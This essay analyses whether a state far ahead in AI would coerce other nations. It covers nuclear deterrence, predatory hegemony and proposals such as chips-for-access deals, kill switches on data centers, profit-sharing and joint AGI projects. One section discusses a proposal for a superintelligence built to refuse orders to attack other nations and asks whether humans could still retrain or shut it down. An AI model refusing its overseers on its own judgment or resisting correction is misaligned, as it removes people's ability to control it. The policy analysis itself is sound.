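Donors also seem to give more when they have something at stake. Counting money from EU institutions, they sent $44.9 billion to Ukraine in 2025, much of it as loans, and $29.2 billion to all of sub-Saharan Africa. European governments had security reasons to help a country that was fighting Russia.

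These figures are consistent with the idea that generosity gets cheaper. If the donors became a hundred times richer and still gave 0.26 percent, their aid would come to about $17 trillion a year, or some $2,500 for each of seven billion people. A hegemon that rich could end a great deal of poverty while giving only a small share of its wealth. But it could still refuse to accept any rules, and the American cuts show how much of the aid a new government could withdraw within a year.

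### When a hegemon wants others to have less

A state may also want others to be worse off. Stephen Walt, in *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), argues that the United States under Trump tries to gain more than its partners do from every transaction. Most great powers do this to their rivals. In Walt's definition, a predatory hegemon also does it to its allies, and prefers a deal that benefits it and harms them to one in which both gain but the allies gain more.

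Such a hegemon might turn to coercion even before AI makes it self-sufficient, in the first row of the table, where it needs much from others and loses much by coercing them. Suppose the other country would gain 40 from fair dealing and lose 60 from coercion. If the hegemon subtracts half of the other country's gain from its own payoff, or adds half of the other country's loss, the value of fair dealing falls from 70 to 50 and the value of coercion rises from 40 to 70.

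Coercion can also harm the hegemon less than it seems, because if the other country gives in to a threat, the hegemon never has to impose the blockade or tariff. Suppose the hegemon would gain 90 if the threat worked, but would gain nothing and lose 50 if it had to carry the threat out. With a 90 percent chance of success, the threat is worth 76 on average, more than the 70 from fair dealing. Walt makes a similar point about Trump's tariff threats, which do Washington little harm when the target gives in quickly and which Trump can postpone when markets react badly.

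Some of these threats have won concessions, at least on paper. According to Walt, EU leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal in July 2025 in the hope of keeping American support for Ukraine, and Japan and South Korea promised investments in return for lower tariffs. But a 40 percent tariff on Brazil did not win a pardon for former president Jair Bolsonaro, and Trump lifted part of it in November after it contributed to higher food prices for Americans.

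Walt expects the strategy to fail because other great powers, above all China, give countries ways to depend less on the United States. His argument is persuasive for the present, but it would be much less so if AI put one state far ahead of all the others, because the countries it coerced would then have no other power to turn to.

### Whether other nations could still retaliate

When coercion is easy, the table sets k, the hegemon's loss from coercing, at 5. Against a country with nuclear weapons, k also has to include the risk of a nuclear strike. If a strike would mean a loss of 10,000, a 1 percent chance of one adds 100 to k, and coercion in the third row goes from a gain of 85 to a loss of 15. If AI reduced the chance to 0.1 percent, coercion would bring a gain of 75 and would again be worth more to the hegemon than fair dealing.

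Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that the danger of nuclear retaliation will probably remain large enough to limit coercion. The United States and South Korea have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet they have largely failed to make it do things it strongly opposes. Winter-Levy argues that in disputes between nuclear powers, the side with more at stake can often prevail over the side with more resources.

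An attacker that wanted to escape retaliation would have to destroy almost all of the other side's weapons at once, without being able to test the plan first. A single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or mislead them with recordings of submarine noise. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident that deterrence would hold if AI advanced very fast, because other countries could be left exposed before they had time to respond.

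Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He argues that past attempts to escape retaliation failed mostly because they were too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the race. He thinks AI could do much of the engineering and paperwork that makes military equipment expensive, cutting the cost of that equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

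In his example, though, the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. A rival could then match each interceptor with another missile at equal cost. Equal cost might not save a rival with a much smaller economy, since the hegemon could outspend it.

Even reliable nuclear deterrence covers only some of what other nations want to protect. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States did not have enough at stake to risk a nuclear war. A state far ahead in AI might win such wars regularly while leaving nuclear-armed countries alone. Goldstein and Salib think that if it could also disarm those countries, it might demand tribute or annex large territories.

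Most nations have no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed ally may protect them, but only if the hegemon believes the ally would risk its own cities. Nations without nuclear weapons can also make an occupation miserable, as the Vietnamese communists and the Taliban did to a technologically superior United States. It is hard to say how far those examples apply to occupiers that use robots, because no government has yet held a hostile country mainly with them.

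Other countries might act before the hegemon's lead became overwhelming. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a self-described work in progress, suggests that they might threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, to obtain a copy of the leading AI. Such threats discourage coercion only while the hegemon is still vulnerable to them. They could also convince its leaders that these countries are too dangerous to leave alone.

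### The cost of ruling without consent

Ikenberry argues that the United States, at the height of its power after 1945, gave up some immediate gains for larger ones later by helping to create institutions that limited its own freedom, such as NATO and the United Nations. Weaker countries feared both that it would dominate them and that it would abandon them. Accepting limits eased both fears, and in return those countries committed themselves to an order that suited the United States.

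Suppose the table's figures are annual, and coercion brings in 85 in the first year but 10 less each year after that as resistance grows, while fair dealing brings in a steady 70. Coercion has the higher total for the first three years, and the totals are equal after the fourth. After ten years, coercion has produced 400 and fair dealing 700. A leader who expects to leave office in three years might still choose coercion.

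Ikenberry expects a wide gap in power to make such a bargain easier, because the strong state can more easily forgo immediate gains and the weak have more to fear without an agreement. But locking in favorable rules is most attractive to a state whose advantage may fade. If a hegemon's leaders expected AI to keep widening their lead, they could get better terms by waiting. AI might also hold down the cost of surveillance and policing, so that coercion would keep bringing in something close to 85.

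Ikenberry's book also concentrates on modern, "non-predator" states, as the historian Roland (2003) noted in a review, so it can't show that a predatory state would learn to restrain itself. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of strategic restraint but doubted his claim that institutions can bind the powerful.

Recent American conduct gives some support to that doubt. Ikenberry argued that democracies can make especially credible commitments and that the post-1945 order had become hard to replace. Yet Trump has called into question whether the United States would defend its allies, sanctioned senior officials of the International Criminal Court and, according to Walt, broken agreements he had negotiated himself. The main institutions still exist and may have made these policies harder to pursue, but they did not prevent them.

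The political scientist David Lake describes the relationship between strong and weak states as an exchange. In *Regional hierarchy* (2009), he argues that a dominant state provides order and protection, and subordinate states comply with its demands and accept its right to make them. If it stops protecting them, they stop treating its authority as legitimate. He reports that subordinate states trade more and follow the dominant state into wars more often, while the dominant state is more likely to help them in a crisis. In *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), he also found that countries in such relationships spend significantly less of their GDP on defense.

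In an interview excerpted in Millennium (2012), Lake said that dominant states are less likely to abuse their authority over subordinates. His evidence shows that authority tends to coincide with restraint, but this may be partly because strong states choose clients with which they already get on well. Authority has not always prevented abuse. Nearly all Latin American countries followed the United States into both world wars, yet in 1954 the United States helped overthrow the government of Guatemala.

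Lake's exchange works only if the dominant state wants what subordinates provide. Many subordinates sent few or no resources in the world wars, so much of their support was symbolic. A self-sufficient hegemon might still enjoy having followers, but it would lose little if they withdrew their approval. It might then stop protecting them, which is closer to neglect than to coercion.

A lack of visible force would not prove that weaker countries had consented. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, argues that the amount of coercion a hegemon uses is an unsatisfactory way to distinguish kinds of hegemon. If everyone believed a hegemon's threats, it might rarely have to carry them out, and its relations with other countries could look peaceful while they gave it whatever it asked for.

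### Voters and companies

The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but never launched a preventive attack. Winter-Levy says that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate one and didn't want to look like the aggressor in another war. Their arsenal was also small at first, so they may have doubted that an attack would succeed. Still, this is one of the better examples of a state declining to use a temporary advantage.

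AI could weaken this restraint without changing anybody's values. Voters often oppose wars because their own soldiers die, and machines could do more of the fighting. Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller nuclear warheads. He thinks this might cut the death toll of an attack on another country's nuclear forces from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which is within the range of wars that governments already start. Voters who cared mainly about the number of deaths might object less.

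Voters can also restrain a government out of self-interest, as they may have done when the Brazilian tariff helped raise food prices. In a self-sufficient country, coercing foreigners would have little effect on grocery bills, so opposition would have to come from people who thought coercion was wrong. Their views would count for much less if the leader's money protected him from the political consequences.

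Companies with foreign customers have a more durable motive to support cooperation, at least while they keep those customers. An AI developer that earned a third of its revenue in Europe would lobby hard against a policy that might close the European market. But a government can override such interests, as Trump did when he started a trade war with China even though American farmers had been selling it billions of dollars' worth of soybeans.

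AI developers may have even less protection than farmers. Forethought expects a government to watch any company that is becoming extremely powerful and take control of it if necessary. The company's wish to keep its foreign customers would then matter only if officials shared it. Companies don't always favor restraint. A mining company might want its government to threaten a country that refused it access to a deposit, and some companies in Leopold's Congo profited directly from forced labor.

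A self-sufficient hegemon would not need trade itself, and few of its companies would sell much abroad, so their interest in foreign sales would no longer restrain it either.

### Why today's trade between strong and weak countries is weak evidence

One reply to these worries is that powerful states already trade with countries they could easily defeat. The United States could overrun most of its neighbors but finds it more profitable to buy from them. On this view, an even more powerful United States would have no reason to behave differently.

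This reply uses history selectively. Walt's examples of predatory hegemons include ancient Athens, the European colonial empires and the Soviet Union in its treatment of its Warsaw Pact allies. Strong states have often taken what they wanted when their victims couldn't do enough to deter them.

When strong states prefer trade to conquest, one reason is that most of a modern country's income comes from people's work, which is difficult to seize. Suppose a neighbor produces 100 a year, of which 70 comes from work and 30 from land, minerals and machines. An invader captures the 30, gets none of the 70 because people flee or resist, and spends 40 on the occupation. It is left 10 worse off, whereas trade would have brought it 20.

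Now suppose AI does most of the work, so that 80 of the 100 comes from land, minerals and machines. An invader could run these with its own AI and would no longer need the inhabitants' cooperation. The same occupation would yield 40, twice as much as trade, so the hegemon could reach a different decision without having become crueler or stronger.

This argument has its own weakness, because a very rich hegemon could also buy what it wanted more easily. Suppose it had an income of 100,000 and lacked only copper, which it could buy for 20 a year. Seizing the mines at a cost of 15 a year would save it 5, which it would hardly notice. Even a slight dislike of killing people, or slight worry about how other countries would react, could be enough to make it buy the copper instead. But buying its own supply would not satisfy a government that wanted control over what others need, as American officials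 did in Venezuela.

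## Ways to preserve the leading state's stake in other nations

Before a hegemon becomes self-sufficient, other nations could try to protect themselves by keeping it dependent on something they control, acquiring a claim on its AI income, getting it to make binding commitments while it still wants their consent, or helping to keep its government answerable to its own people. Most of these proposals use leverage that the other nations have now and expect to lose, so a promise from the hegemon is worth little unless something will still enforce it after that leverage is gone.

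### Chips and support in exchange for AI

Tom Davidson's 2026 plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, relies on the United States wanting their help against China. American AI companies need allies' chips and chipmaking machines, and Washington wants allies' diplomatic and military support. Davidson proposes that middle powers keep providing these in return for frontier AI, on the same commercial terms that American companies get and with comparable access for their armed forces.

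He also wants the American side to lose a lot if it goes back on the deal. A middle power could host data centers for AI companies, use so much AI that the companies would lose heavily by cutting the country off, and invest billions or even trillions of dollars in the companies in return for guaranteed access. It could also build the factories, robots and batteries that AI needs, and earn part of the profit.

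Davidson doubts that a country can bargain well without another supplier of AI, and he sees only China as an option. Middle powers should therefore be ready to sell their chips to China if the United States refuses them AI good enough for their national security. This threat would put pressure on the United States, but it would also give it a reason to build its own chip factories faster. The threat also wouldn't be credible if China fell far behind in AI.

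Once the United States had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it might not need foreign chips or allies. Davidson suggests "kill switches" that would then let allies destroy American data centers if Washington withdrew their access to AI. Suppose the data centers produce 1,000 a year and sharing AI with allies costs the United States 20. A switch that covered only a tenth of the data centers would put 100 at risk, more than the United States would save by breaking the deal. The switch would therefore make the United States depend on its allies' cooperation even after other kinds of dependence had ended. But allies would have to be willing to use it against a much stronger country that could retaliate, and the United States could keep building data centers that the switch didn't cover.

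### Contracts with AI companies

Leicht also recommends trading data centers for access, but he would sign with the companies rather than with Washington. He told 80,000 Hours that a technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble when American negotiators brought in food safety standards. OpenAI then backed away from a data center project that was part of the agreement, citing copyright rules and energy prices. OpenAI's decision counts against his advice, since it shows that companies can back away from deals too.

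In Leicht's version, a country that could get a large data center running within 18 to 24 months would ask that any AI model sold in the United States also be sold in that country. If the U.S. government later considered restricting exports, the AI company would risk losing contracts and computing capacity, so it would lobby for an exemption.

Such a contract would not have prevented the loss of Fable 5, because it would have given foreign customers only the same access as Americans, who lost the model too. Shortly afterwards, Leicht (2026) conceded in *The Moonshot* that economic self-interest does not really bind the current administration. If he is right, company contracts are mainly useful against commercial favoritism, in cases where officials have no strong feelings about the outcome. Chatham House similarly calls alignment with one superpower a bet on that superpower's continued willingness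 to provide access, and advises countries to write down the terms and keep a way out.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends keeping software compatible with several companies' models so that no supplier can raise prices at will. A supplier might also ration its service when computing is scarce, so a country needs data centers at home or suppliers in several places. To prepare for a complete cutoff, he suggests secure computers for essential government work and a weaker model in reserve, perhaps from the French company Mistral.

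Leicht also wants countries to hold on to whatever AI makes scarcer and more valuable. Governments would screen foreign purchases of specialized factories. Manufacturers would install sensors and flexible production lines, so that an American AI company would rather work with them than build a replacement at home. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise advise middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. None of this requires a promise from the hegemon, but the protection ends when American robots can make the same things.

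Davidson and Leicht disagree most clearly about China. Leicht thinks the United States should remain the preferred supplier even if China offered a competitive export program, though he accepts that some countries may do well by playing the two against each other. He is also less keen than Davidson on buying shares in AI companies, which he compares to an undiversified sovereign wealth fund. He objects to relying on the dividends to pay for social disruption, whereas Davidson wants the shares mainly as a way to get access. A company could guarantee access to a foreign shareholder, but it could honor the guarantee only if Washington allowed the sale.

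### What a rival frontier model would cost

Davidson advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI because they would struggle to catch up. Leicht usually agrees, but in *The Moonshot* he estimates what a serious attempt by a group of democracies would require over four years. He warns that his figures could be far off and vouches only for their order of magnitude.

| Expense | Billions of dollars |
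|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit opposition at home | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying teams and technology from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing until the data centers open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help write code | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

This comes to about $125 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, and concludes that middle powers should concentrate on critical and regulated uses where control matters more than price. Leicht replies in effect that the comparison is misleading, because those companies need much of their computing to serve billions of customers, which his project would not do at first.

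The project's political obstacles look harder to overcome than its financial ones. Leicht expects the European Union, Canada and Australia to be the most likely members, while Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably prefer their own arrangements with Washington. The United States could tempt members away one at a time, so each would have to make a contribution it couldn't take back. The project would also need about three million advanced Nvidia chips, whose export Washington could block. The members would respond by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines and materials, partly in the hope that Nvidia would lobby Washington for them. But if they used their best leverage to protect the project, they could not also use it to bargain for access to American models.

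Leicht rejects cheaper efforts to stay a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best models, followers can't see what they are supposed to copy, and second-best AI won't protect them anyway. If Washington doesn't restrict access, importing the models is cheaper. His argument leaves out a short or partial cutoff, though he recommends a reserve model for that case in *Import Imperatives*.

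He doesn't expect the full project to happen. In June he told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the price. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to his essay, praises its honesty but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. If the project did succeed, its members would keep their own AI however little the United States needed them. They would still have to defend themselves against a hegemon that wanted their land or minerals.

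### Giving other nations a share of the profits

Other proposals would leave AI in American hands and send part of the income abroad. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) suggests that AI companies promise to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits become enormous relative to the world economy. Suppose a company pledges 20 percent of any profits above 1 percent of world output. If world output is $100 trillion and the company makes $3 trillion in profit, it owes $400 billion, or about $50 for each person on Earth.

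A company may sign a windfall clause because it doesn't yet know whether it will ever have to pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models competing developers and finds that companies gain by joining under a wide range of conditions, and rarely want to withdraw even after learning one another's capabilities. In practice, the clause has mostly gone unused, according to Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend*, which proposes starting with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on electricity for large AI data centers. At $3, a one-gigawatt center running all year would pay about $26 million. That is too little to change anyone's life, but it would establish a fund and get companies used to paying into it.

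A signed pledge binds the company, and the courts of its home country would have to enforce it. The government could still tax the profits first or forbid the transfer.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes relying on ownership instead of donations. The leading AI companies would sell shares widely abroad, even to rival governments, with any one country limited to perhaps 20 percent. The companies' home government would promise not to nationalize them, impose punitive taxes or make foreigners sell. Some of the data centers would be in other countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the home government broke these promises.

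Shares would spread ownership only somewhat more widely than a project owned by Americans alone. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for shares worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Countries with no savings to invest would get almost nothing unless somebody bought shares for them.

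### Oil funds and the reason to keep paying

Norway and Alaska are the usual models for sharing resource income. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and its governments normally spend only about what they expect the fund to earn. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its own fund. When the state was short of money in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and Alaska's supreme court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The dividend survived, no doubt partly because its recipients can vote.

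Foreigners have no vote in either place, and neither fund owes them anything, so the two funds offer little evidence that a hegemon would keep sharing its income with other nations.

But Norway also receives payments from abroad. Its sovereign wealth fund owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, many of them American, and collects dividends that Norway could never force the United States to pay. Bostrom would say this works because powerful Americans own shares in the same companies and don't want to weaken the laws that protect their own property. This is probably the best reason to think that payments to other nations could continue after those nations lose the leverage to demand them.

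Owning shares gives other countries only limited protection, because a government can single out foreigners. The United States froze Iran's assets during the embassy hostage crisis without endangering Americans' savings. It would also have less reason to reassure foreign investors if AI profits ever paid for all the country's investment. Shares are still safer than a promise of aid, but they are safest for countries on good terms with Washington.

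A hegemon might also keep paying other countries, even if it were self-sufficient, because it wanted them to refrain from building dangerous AI or weapons. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the US government could use money or monitored access to advanced models to win international agreements. The money would then go to countries able to cause trouble rather than to the poorest, as with Gulf rulers' payments at home.

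The form of the payment also matters. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, compare sharing money, access to AI, and the resources for developing it. Money gives recipients the most freedom, but no say over the technology. Access is easier to arrange, but can create a dependence that the leading state uses for influence. Computing power and training would help countries build their own AI, so a leading state may be least willing to share them.

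### AI systems that refuse to attack

The second stage of Davidson's plan is a fallback for middle powers that see the United States heading for total dominance. They would demand that the United States design its superintelligence never to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. It could still outgrow them, and they would have little influence over it, but their citizens could be rich and live without American interference.

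Davidson argues optimistically that the United States would give up little by doing this, because seizing control of other nations isn't one of its important goals. In return, those nations would cooperate with it economically and refrain from attacking its data centers or threatening nuclear war. Trump's threats over Greenland make the claim about American goals harder to accept than it would have been a few years ago.

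Davidson is doubtful about the plan himself. The refusal would be binding only if American officials could not get around it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws, or sending the army to destroy the data centers where it runs. The United States would therefore have to give up military and political power to a machine permanently, which Davidson expects many people would find insane.

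Verification would be just as hard. Foreign inspectors might check how a company had trained a model, but they would also need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the model. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks a gradual handover is more likely, with no clear moment when people lose the ability to take back control.

A weaker version could still do some good. If military AI refused to plan an invasion, officials would have to replace or retrain it, which would take time and might become public. The refusal would obstruct a leader much as the shah's deserting soldiers did in 1979. But the designers would have to decide what counts as interference, since an AI that refused to bomb a country might still help to blockade it or cut off its banks.

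Forethought has also sketched a joint project to develop AGI, modeled on Intelsat, the international satellite organization founded in 1964. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founding members together 15 percent. Countries that kept to the rules would share 10 percent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones would need two thirds of the vote. Half of the computing power would be located on other founders' territory, which would give them more protection than their votes if the United States ignored the rules.

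### Keeping the hegemon's government accountable

Davidson thinks middle powers have an interest in keeping the United States a free-market democracy. Competing AI companies would sell to them more cheaply than a monopoly would, and he expects that a democratic government would be more likely to maintain its alliances with other democracies. He suggests middle powers press for transparency about how the AI in the US government is supposed to behave, and argue for military AI that obeys international law.

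The protection that American elections and courts give other nations doesn't depend on America needing those nations, so it could last longer than most. But foreigners can't do much to protect these institutions, and American voters may not mind if their government breaks its promises abroad.

Plans to share AI profits at home could make voters less willing to share them abroad. Value The Markets' *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans* compares OpenAI's proposed fund to a dividend from oil royalties. If such a fund paid out $1 trillion a year, each American would get about $2,900, or about $125 if the money were divided among everyone in the world. A politician who proposed sharing it abroad would be asking voters to accept a visible cut in their own payments.

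Leicht opposes government stakes in AI companies partly because they would make the companies harder to regulate. If citizens' accounts held AI shares, the companies could warn that a strict safety law would make everybody poorer. They could say the same about a treaty that limited their sales or sent profits overseas.

### Promises made before dependence ends

Suppose the hegemon loses 10 a year by sharing AI, but other nations could make it lose 30 a year by withholding chips, so it shares. Ten years later it has built its own chip factories, and the most they could make it lose is 5 a year. It would then gain 5 a year by breaking the agreement. A fifty-year treaty doesn't change this calculation unless breaking it would bring some other loss.

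| Proposal | When the parties must agree | What enforces it | Once the hegemon no longer needs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and support for access to AI | While American companies need foreign chips | Threats to stop supplies or sell to China | Fails |
| Access contracts with companies | Before they build the data centers | Courts and company lobbying | Weakens as companies need foreign sites less |
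| Kill switches, or computers on foreign soil | Before most computing is out of reach | Other nations' ability to destroy or seize machines | Works if they can still do enough damage |
| Allied frontier model | Soon, because the price keeps rising | The members' own control, and threats over chip supplies while they build it | Works if the project keeps up |
| Control of scarce inputs | No agreement needed, but before foreigners buy them | The hegemon's lack of a substitute | Fails |
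| Profit-sharing pledges | Before anyone knows which company will win | Courts in the company's home country | Works only if the government allows payment |
| Foreign shareholding | While foreigners can still afford the shares | Property law, and data centers abroad | Works if the government respects foreign owners |
| AI that refuses to attack | Before the lead is overwhelming | The AI's own behavior | Works if nobody can retrain or replace it |
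| Accountable government | Before officials can do without their citizens | Elections, courts and a free press | Works as far as voters care about foreigners |

Other nations will probably have the most bargaining power early, and it may decline quickly. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that once AI has largely automated AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. That claim is too strong, but no middle power should count on having more leverage later.

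Early on, however, few governments take the danger seriously enough to use their leverage. A finance minister who doubts that superintelligence is coming won't threaten to stop selling chips over it. An American president with the same doubts might sign away future profits for little in return, because he doesn't expect them to exist. Profit-sharing pledges and foreign shareholding therefore suit this period better than threats.

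If leaders in both the United States and the middle powers became convinced that AI was more than just another very important technology, the middle powers would make much stronger threats, but the United States would also see more to gain by going ahead alone. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely in this scenario, but considers the scenario itself less likely than one in which American leaders remain unconvinced.

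Its draft treaty would run into the timing problem. The opening terms are temporary, and the members would settle permanent ones within five years after developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might need the other members very little. Their main leverage would be the computers on their own territory, so they would be wise to settle who controls those machines in the first treaty.
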